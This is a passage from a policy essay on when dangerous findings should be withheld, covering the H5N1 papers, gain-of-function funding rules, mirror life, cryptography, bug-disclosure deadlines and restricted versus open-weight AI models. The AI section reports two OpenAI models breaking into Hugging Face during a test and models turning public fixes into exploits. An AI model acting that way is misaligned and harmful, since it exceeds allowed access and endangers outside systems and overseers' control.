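H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that can be deadly to people but has not spread easily among them. In 2011 two laboratories made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread in humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, so the basic finding was a useful warning to health officials.

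The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that had funded both studies, on research that people could misuse. The board's members feared that the papers would enable someone to recreate such a virus. According to a *Nature* report that SEJ (2012) reprinted, they also feared that more laboratories would start working on these viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out certain details.

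The board had no power to enforce its advice, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that NIH agreed with it and that both journals held the papers. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in their work, according to Tiki-Toki's *H5N1* timeline.

Under the board's plan, selected scientists would still receive the full papers, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. But there was no system for delivering them. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals had agreed in principle to remove details only if the government created one. At the end of March, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) still called such a system a critical need and mentioned unresolved legal questions. Without it, removing the details would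 have kept them from health officials in countries where the virus was spreading, as well as from anyone who might misuse them.

In February, a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) had supported full publication. The two laboratories revised their papers and presented more data. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and also received a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

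The majority doubted that Fouchier's mutations had produced a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so they thought nobody could soon use the paper to cause a disaster. The minority thought that the modified viruses seemed about as dangerous as the natural strain and that the paper would directly enable misuse.

They also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority expected that knowing the mutations would help officials monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines to stockpile. It also feared that other countries would be less willing to cooperate if the United States seemed to be hiding health information. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along a different path, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract officials from more important ones. It added that existing monitoring systems could not have detected a highly transmissible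 virus before it spread.

Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that on 20 April the director of NIH and the health secretary accepted the recommendation. The journals published both papers within months. The board therefore delayed the details by about half a year, which gave the authors time to clarify what they had found.

A longer delay might not have kept the method rare. Two laboratories had obtained similar results using what the board called well-known techniques, and the board expected others to try more experiments of this type.

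No known attack or pandemic has come from the papers, but this does not show that publication was safe. If publication created a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, the chance of fourteen years without one would be 98.6%. With a yearly risk of one in a hundred, it would be 87%. Fourteen years without a disaster therefore do little to distinguish these two risks, although one is ten times the other.

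The benefits are also hard to measure. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson argues that nobody properly weighed them against the risks before the experiments. He criticises a 2012 article by Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, that defended such work as a way to stay ahead of natural pandemics. Wain-Hobson points out that virologists had never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one came from a coronavirus, not H5N1. This is a strong reply to the claim that the research would predict pandemics, but a weaker one to the board majority's more modest claim that the mutations would help officials judge how dangerous a known virus had become.

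### From editing papers to refusing funds

By the time the advisory board saw the H5N1 papers, the experiments were complete and reviewers had read the results. The board concluded that officials should identify such risks early in the research. The government had released a policy based on this principle the day before the board announced its votes.

Later policies focused on whether the government should pay for the experiments. In 2014 the Obama administration announced a pause on some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. As Reason (2025) reports, the pause covered work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The first Trump administration introduced a framework in 2017, and the Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024.

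Institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. But on 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH then said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest until the new policy was in place.

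The White House office missed its deadline. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order, and NIH announced it on 28 July.

Under the U.S. Government policy, agencies cannot fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
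3. helping it resist treatment or avoid detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Reviewers can count an information hazard as a harm to society, so they can consider what people might learn from an experiment as well as what might escape from the laboratory. The policy allows purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. But the policy applies if a scientist proposes to make the agent in a laboratory.

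Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and believes it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Others, including an American microbiology society, are less pleased and worry about future outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

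The 2012 vote suggests that this fear is reasonable. Eighteen experts read the same completed paper, questioned its authors and still split 12 to 6 over whether it was too dangerous to publish. Reviewers of funding proposals will not have a completed paper to read. For borderline cases, the policy tells scientists to count an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it highly unlikely, even if technically possible. Reviewers could easily disagree about which description fits a given outcome.

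The new system was not fully in operation in early October 2026. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until NIH had set its own requirements. The independent review body for borderline proposals was not due until 18 October. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 days in another, and NIH is using the shorter period, which ends on 17 November. Some projects will therefore have been on hold for well over a year before they can go through the new review.

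### A warning about mirror life

The new policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. They are covered by a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Almost all proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that enzymes and important parts of the immune system work by recognising molecules' shapes, so they often cannot act on mirror versions. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be less able to attack a mirror bacterium. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might therefore spread through people,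 animals, plants and the wider environment.

On 12 December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned about this danger in *Science*. HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* reports that the group included two Nobel laureates and also released a 299-page technical report. The scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. They estimated that the ability to create them was at least ten years away and would require major technical advances and large investment.

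Several of the scientists who warned against creating mirror organisms had previously seen them as a long-term scientific goal and changed their minds after studying the risks. Their warning is more credible because they had an interest in reaching the opposite conclusion.

The group that warned about mirror bacteria had no authority to stop anyone, and it did not rely on secrecy. Its members could explain their fears publicly with less risk than Szilard because nobody was close to being able to make a mirror bacterium. The people most likely to make one first were also scientists with good intentions. If the group had kept quiet, those scientists might have continued without knowing why they should stop.

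The public warning about mirror life also carries a risk, because it gives people who want a weapon a detailed argument that a mirror bacterium might make a good one. That argument will still be available if the technology becomes easy to use. Whether the warning was worth this risk will depend partly on whether governments use the time it gave them to make such organisms harder to build.

### Objections and commitments

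Some doubts concern the biology, because nobody has observed a mirror organism and the predictions rest on experiments with mirror molecules and on general principles. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, although the group argues that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report by KZ24, says that, according to British scientific advisers, the mirrored structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. The report adds that it would be an overstatement to say such a bacterium would certainly destroy all life on Earth.

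The most informative way to reduce this uncertainty about the biology would be to build a mirror bacterium in a secure laboratory and test it. But doing so would create the danger the test was meant to measure, because perfect biological containment does not exist, according to John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute.

Deciding which research to stop is also hard. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. Most proposals would therefore allow work on mirror molecules and ban only the creation of mirror organisms that can reproduce. But Cara (2026) explains in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists expect people to first learn to make mirror versions of life's building blocks and then use them to make whole organisms. Some of the permitted research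 could thus help people create the banned organisms.

Support for a ban has grown since the warning. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes Glass as saying in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that nobody should create mirror life. KZ24 lists several developments from 2026:

- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that mirror cells able to reproduce might, in some scenarios, spread among people or in the environment, with potentially catastrophic results.
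- In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life.
- On 28 September specialists in synthetic biology, biosecurity and regulation met at a conference on mirror life in Singapore.
- *The Economist* urged countries to agree not to fund the creation of mirror organisms, to monitor orders for unusual biochemical components, and to limit the help that AI systems could give.

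These are mostly warnings and proposals. The American funding ban is a firmer commitment, but it does not cover private money or foreign governments. Ireland notes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might expect.

An agreement would have to be very reliable once the technology existed. Suppose twenty laboratories could build a mirror bacterium, and each had a one in a hundred chance of doing so each year. The chance that at least one would succeed within ten years is 87%. To keep it below 10%, each laboratory's yearly chance would have to be less than about one in 1,900.

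No laboratory could build a mirror bacterium today, so the absence of one is little evidence that the warning will work. The best evidence so far is that several scientists who once hoped to build one are now trying to prevent anyone from doing so.

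## What withholding achieved with software and AI models

Fission stayed secret for a while partly because few laboratories could do the crucial experiments. Software lacks this protection because anyone who has a program can copy it for free, so a single release can make it available to everyone. But free copying also helps defenders, who can send one repair to hundreds of millions of machines.

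### Cryptography leaves the government

Until the 1970s, governments held most of the knowledge of how to encrypt and decrypt information. *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) describes how Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, and his graduate students clashed with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The NSA feared that public research on cryptography would severely hamper its work. Hellman's group thought private companies would need good encryption too, because society was coming to depend on computers.

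Hellman and his collaborator Whitfield Diffie had helped to invent public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never shared a secret communicate privately over a line that anyone can tap. They were also fighting the NSA over the Data Encryption Standard, an encryption method meant for commercial use. According to a 2003 paper by Jay Stowsky, quoted by Gizmodo, the NSA had agreed to cooperate with IBM on the standard in return for the right to review the work before publication and regulate the length of the encryption key. The length affected how hard messages would be to read, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

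American law banned unlicensed weapons exports, and a public talk about encryption could count as one if the law was read broadly. SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* recounts that in 1977 Hellman seemed more likely to end up in federal prison than on a stage. Stanford's lawyer told him that publishing would not in itself break the law, but the lawyer could not rule out a prosecution under the export rules. Hellman's group presented its work anyway. According to The Encryption Compendium, this signalled the end of the government's control over cryptographic knowledge inside the United States.

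The government still had other ways to restrict the research. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the patent office ordered the inventor George Davida not to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The NSA also sought a law to limit publication, but this conflicted with the aims of Congress and the Carter administration. The agency then turned to a voluntary system, in which researchers and journals would seek its approval before publishing. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review note, judged that this system had failed.

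Gregory Breit's voluntary system for withholding fission papers had worked in 1940, when most of the authors agreed that their results were dangerous, but many cryptographers believed that publishing theirs would protect people. Others were also likely to rediscover whatever was withheld. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* pointed out in 1981 that any competent mathematician in the right fields could do this work, so withholding American results might not have kept foreign governments from developing better codes.

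Hellman and Diffie's mathematics became part of the foundation of internet security. If the NSA had kept the field to itself, companies might have had to rely on encryption whose strength the agency had limited. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much information the agency lost because the work was published. Encryption can shield criminals and hostile states, but it is mainly defensive, so the episode is better evidence about withholding defences than about withholding weapons.

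### Ninety days to repair a flaw

When someone privately reports a flaw in a program, the maker may delay fixing it until an attacker discovers it too. People who find flaws therefore usually set a deadline and publish the flaw when the deadline passes.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows up to 14 extra days when a fix is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

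Makers usually meet the deadline. When Google revised the policy for 2020, it said makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. Makers may respond more slowly when someone less prominent than Google reports a flaw.

A fix protects users only once it reaches their machines. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, in which the company that wrote the faulty code may have a fix ready but other companies that use the code in their products have yet to pass it on. Since July 2025 the team has therefore announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, whom it notified, which product has the flaw and when the deadline expires. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) is ambivalent about this change. The announcement pressures companies to prepare, but attackers can also learn from it which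 product to examine.

Reporting a flaw privately works best when one organisation can repair everyone's copy of the software. In February 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, more than anyone had reported in any single month of 2025. Anthropic says that Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then gained access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 423 security bugs in April. Mozilla had fixed roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

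Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can now win decisively, whereas before they could only hope to make attacks expensive. That may be true of a browser with a full-time security team and automatic updates, but a hospital with old equipment can't repair its software as quickly.

### When the repair reveals the flaw

Withholding a description of a flaw is less useful if the public can see the repair. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix can appear in the published code before users receive it, and an expert who compares the old code with the new can often work out what was wrong.

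Few attackers used to have the time and skill to turn a software fix into a working attack. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do so for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also succeeded with 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although Microsoft does not publish that source code.

Outsiders can now do something similar with a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Using only information available when each version came out, the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preparation and early tests, so a newcomer could not necessarily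 have built an attack for $1,000.

The same model failed against Google's Chrome browser, despite similar spending. Ament and colleagues do not think this shows that Chrome is safe from a better model or a better-prepared attacker. They also make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. During the work, they found an unpublished flaw in Firefox and reported it privately to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release.

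Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose developers publish fixes evenly through the week and each fix ships in the next update. An attacker who needed more than a week to exploit a fix would always be too late, but one who needed two days would be in time for 71% of fixes, and one who needed 12 hours would be in time for 93%. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. This restriction is very mild because it delays publication by days and burdens defenders little.

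### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

AI developers have tried longer delays. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company worried that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version at first and published larger ones in stages. Two recent graduates released a recreation of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

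By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been small from the start, or people may have used the delay to prepare. The staged release showed that a developer could publish a model gradually, though each stage was irreversible.

By 2026 the companies had stronger reasons for caution. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), states that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides some outside support. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the model was a major advance in this ability.

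Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In September, OpenAI similarly reserved the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. In November, it offered a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers of its Daybreak programme.

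Companies would have found some of the flaws without early access, so the number found does not show how much early access helped. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, summarizes a study that tried to measure this. Thirteen large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview increased their disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, when judged against 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. Judged against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, or roughly 12 extra flaws per firm each month.

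The smaller figure is probably the better guide, since large firms outside China resemble the thirteen more closely. But Anthropic chose the participants, and they may have been about to improve their security anyway. The study also counted only flaws that firms disclosed, and these vary in importance. Some of the benefit may have gone to other firms, because independent researchers who had looked for flaws in the thirteen firms' software moved on to other companies' products.

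### How far behind the open models are

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, while the developer of a closed model lets people use it only through a service. Withholding the weights delays open access to a model's abilities only until someone else publishes a model that is as good.

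In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months under October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind in December.

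General ability is an imperfect guide to dangerous ability, so in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate for cybersecurity alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and estimated the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

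On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. In one, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on this test, since it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best even then.

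AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trails the frontier vary in the same way. Barry published Epoch's figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated a lag of about four months, according to *Anthropic*, an Italian news report from IlSoftware.it. The two organisations combined different tests, and a model can be closer to the frontier on some tests than on others.

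On one test of exploiting known flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Judging by this test alone, Anthropic's restriction delayed open access to this level of ability by between four and five months, from April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

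A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because the best models improve quickly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. The length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind. On that trend, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

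The lag also depends on what the developers of open models decide. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai had waited longer, another developer might have published first because of the unilateralist's curse.

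### What defenders can do in four months

Project Zero allows 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it, about four months in total. If a closed model stays four months ahead and every repair takes that long, only flaws reported on the first day will be fixed everywhere before an equally capable open model arrives. Faster repairs would leave time to fix flaws reported later as well.

The table assumes that defenders find flaws at a steady rate throughout the head start. It shows what share of these flaws users will have repaired by the end.

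| Time from finding a flaw to users installing the fix | Head start of 4 months (120 days) | Head start of 7 months (210 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 88% | 93% |
| 30 days | 75% | 86% |
| 60 days | 50% | 71% |
| 120 days | 0% | 43% |

If repairs take 60 days, cutting that to 14 would do more than extending the head start from four months to seven. Defenders would do better still if they found most of the flaws early, as Mozilla apparently did in April. But the table includes only flaws that defenders find. An open model may later find others, including some in products whose makers never had early access.

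The head start also doesn't help against a danger that nobody can fix. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, four months might not be long enough to develop a vaccine, let alone vaccinate everyone. We also can't use the cybersecurity estimates to predict how long such a head start would last, because AISI warns against applying them to other abilities.

### Arguments over open weights

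AISI gives several reasons to want open models despite the risk. People can run them privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that nobody will alter or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, which lets outsiders examine how a model works as well as what it produces, without asking the developer's permission.

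Open models also help people defend themselves when no company has approved them to use its restricted models. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models for cybersecurity, and that nobody can predict who will need them next. It argues that most countries and companies may have no realistic alternative to open models for now.

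The attack on Hugging Face also shows a limit of withholding. At least one of the two models was not yet public, and it still caused harm outside the company that built it. Restricting a model reduces the number of people who can use it, but its developer can still have an accident or lose control of it.

If a few American companies choose who receives the strongest defences, they also gain influence over everyone else's security, and their governments may too. Open weights reduce that influence but do not give everyone equal power, because running a large model still takes money and skill. The cost is falling, though. Mediafax reports that in tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives in simulated break-ins at $2 to $3 per attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model completed 81% at $17 to $46. Vals' chief executive argues that low prices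 also help companies test their own systems.

The main objection to releasing a model openly is that nobody can take it back. According to AISI, people can remove an open model's safeguards and run it unmonitored, and the developer permanently loses the power to stop them. The maker of a faulty browser can usually send out a fix that most users will want, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version.

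People also disagree about whether defenders can use open models as quickly as attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different targets. Mozilla can use a model to find a flaw and repair it for everyone, but a hospital has to wait for its suppliers' fixes and then install them without interrupting care.

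There was little evidence of harm at first. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Later that month, a wave of critical flaws emerged that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and reconsidered his position.

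Open models, closed models or people could have found the flaws in that wave, and a disclosed flaw may never have been used in a successful attack. But the lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 was also weak evidence that it was safe to release. An attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

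## Weighing whether a restriction is justified

A secret can hold and still not have been worth keeping. Withholding the botulinum sequence kept it from possible attackers, but it also held up the scientists who later found that an existing antitoxin worked. Someone with a dangerous result therefore has to ask more than whether they can keep it quiet. A restriction is easiest to defend if it meets seven conditions:

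1. The harm would be catastrophic and hard to reverse.
2. Open publication would add materially to the danger.
3. Rediscovery would be slow enough for the delay to matter.
4. People would use the delay to build a defence.
5. The benefits lost would be smaller than the harm avoided.
6. No milder measure would do.
7. Those who impose the restriction would have to answer for it, and others could review it.

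### What is necessary and what is a matter of degree

Two of these conditions, how bad the harm would be and how well people would use the delay, are matters of degree. A software company can reasonably hide a flaw for a few weeks, even though the flaw could never end civilisation, because hiding it does little harm. Only a severe restriction, such as a ban or lasting secrecy, needs the prospect of an irreversible disaster to justify it. A delay is worth far more if people use it to develop a defence, but postponing a disaster has some value even if no defence is coming.

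The other five are necessary. If publication adds nothing to the danger, or others will make the discovery next week, a restriction has drawbacks and almost no benefit. If a milder measure would prevent as much harm, the extra severity achieves nothing. Accountability matters because officials will sometimes be wrong about the rest, and without a review nobody can correct them. In an emergency, a laboratory may have to withhold a result first and explain itself afterwards, but the emergency does not justify delaying the explanation for months.

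Whether the benefits of publishing a result outweigh the harms depends heavily on probabilities. Suppose that publishing would add a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people. Withholding the result would save 8,000 lives on average. If the same result would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 people, publishing is better. If the added chance were instead one in 10,000, withholding the result would save 800,000 lives on average, far more than the treatment would.

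A decision-maker will rarely be sure about any of the five necessary conditions. Someone who was 80% confident in each one, and treated them as independent, would be only 33% confident that all five held. When the possible harm is very large, such doubt is a reason to begin with a strict but short restriction and to extend it only if further evidence supports doing so.

### A browser flaw and a germ with no defence

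The conditions lead to very different answers for a flaw in a popular web browser and for the design of a germ that spreads from person to person, kills most of those it infects and has no vaccine or treatment.

| Condition | Browser flaw | Germ with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, irreversible harm | Unlikely, since victims can usually recover | Billions could die, and nobody could recall the germ |
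| Publication adds to the danger | Yes, until users install a fix | Yes, if the design is the hardest part to find |
| Rediscovery is slow enough | Often, since a fix may take only weeks | Uncertain, but even one year could be valuable |
| People use the delay for defence | The maker writes and ships a fix | They can improve general protection and look for a vaccine |
| Benefits lost are smaller | Yes for a short delay, but not for permanent secrecy | Yes, unless very valuable research depends on the design |
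| No milder measure would do | A delay with a deadline is enough | A fixed delay is not enough, but sharing with vetted defenders may be safe |
| Accountability | The finder publishes eventually, so anyone can judge | Independent reviewers need access to the secret |

The browser flaw justifies delaying publication by weeks or months, with a deadline like Project Zero's. If the flaw stayed secret permanently, other programmers would never learn from the mistake.

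Withholding the germ's design is justified for as long as there is no defence against it, provided that independent reviewers keep checking the decision. The most doubtful condition is that nobody else will soon rediscover the design. Suppose another laboratory will publish the same design in a year, and a public design creates a one in a thousand chance each year of killing eight billion people. The year of secrecy still saves eight million lives on average, but it only postpones the danger unless someone uses the time to reduce it.

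People who discover how to make a dangerous germ can help society prepare for it without revealing the design. Bostrom recommends promoting work that is mainly protective, such as monitoring outbreaks, strengthening public health services and improving air filters. Thousands of people can do this work without learning which germ prompted it. A vaccine is harder because its developers may need to know the secret. Once enough people had received an effective vaccine, the case for secrecy would become much weaker.

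### Whether slowing down prolongs the danger

Some economists think caution can itself be dangerous. Humanity already has nuclear weapons and can alter pathogens, so slowing technological progress may prolong its exposure to existing risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this idea.

The model starts with a hazard rate $\delta$, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk $X$, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is $e^{-X}$. Suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, $A$, and that $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which technology advances. Then

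$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

The risk from each level of technology is roughly its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there, so moving through a dangerous level twice as fast about halves the risk. If a dangerous period lasts 100 years with a hazard of one in a thousand per year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. At double speed, the period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to about 4.9%. If progress stopped permanently during the period, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

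Faster progress can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe this decade, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner, and still lower the chance that catastrophe ever happens. It lowers that long-term chance only if later technology is safe enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain whether or not progress temporarily speeds up.

A second reason to expect faster growth to help is that people will give up more consumption for safety as they become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk could then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after a similar one proposed for inequality. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. People who expected a prosperous future would also spend more on protecting it now. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell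 and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

They also show when acceleration could do harm. In one example, safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls as $(1+t)^{-2}$, where $t$ is time. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative risk is 2 and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative risk is infinite and civilisation has no chance. We would be in roughly this position if safety regulators couldn't speed up when laboratories did.

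The danger may also come from the act of discovery, as when a virology experiment goes wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they call the risk from living with existing technology state risk. If the hazard at any moment is proportional to the speed of discovery, doing the same experiments sooner does not directly change the total risk. If it is proportional to the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard and halves the time, so the total risk doubles. Never doing the experiments would remove their risk.

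2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business article about the paper, overlooks much of this when it concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure. It even quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner saying that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

The argument from wealth faces further objections. According to a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that the model treats safety policy as a collective decision by the whole world. Rival countries may each want a safer world but still take risks to get ahead. The philosopher David Thorstad, according to an online *Summary* of his work, thinks the worst risks probably come from advancing technology rather than consumption, so a society's willingness to consume less might do little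 to reduce them. Aschenbrenner accepted in the earlier version that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

Even if the model is right, it supports speeding up technology in general, and withholding one germ's design does not require anyone to stop work on vaccines, clean energy or medicine. The argument is much stronger against a ban on a whole field, particularly if the field also produces defences against its own dangers.

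### What makes a pause useful

A pause helps most if people learn how to make the next step safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing stronger AI and researching safety. In the model, running the current AI system and developing a stronger one both carry risk. Pausing development removes only the development risk, and only while the pause lasts. If the company uses the spare computing power only to serve customers, it learns nothing that would make later development safer.

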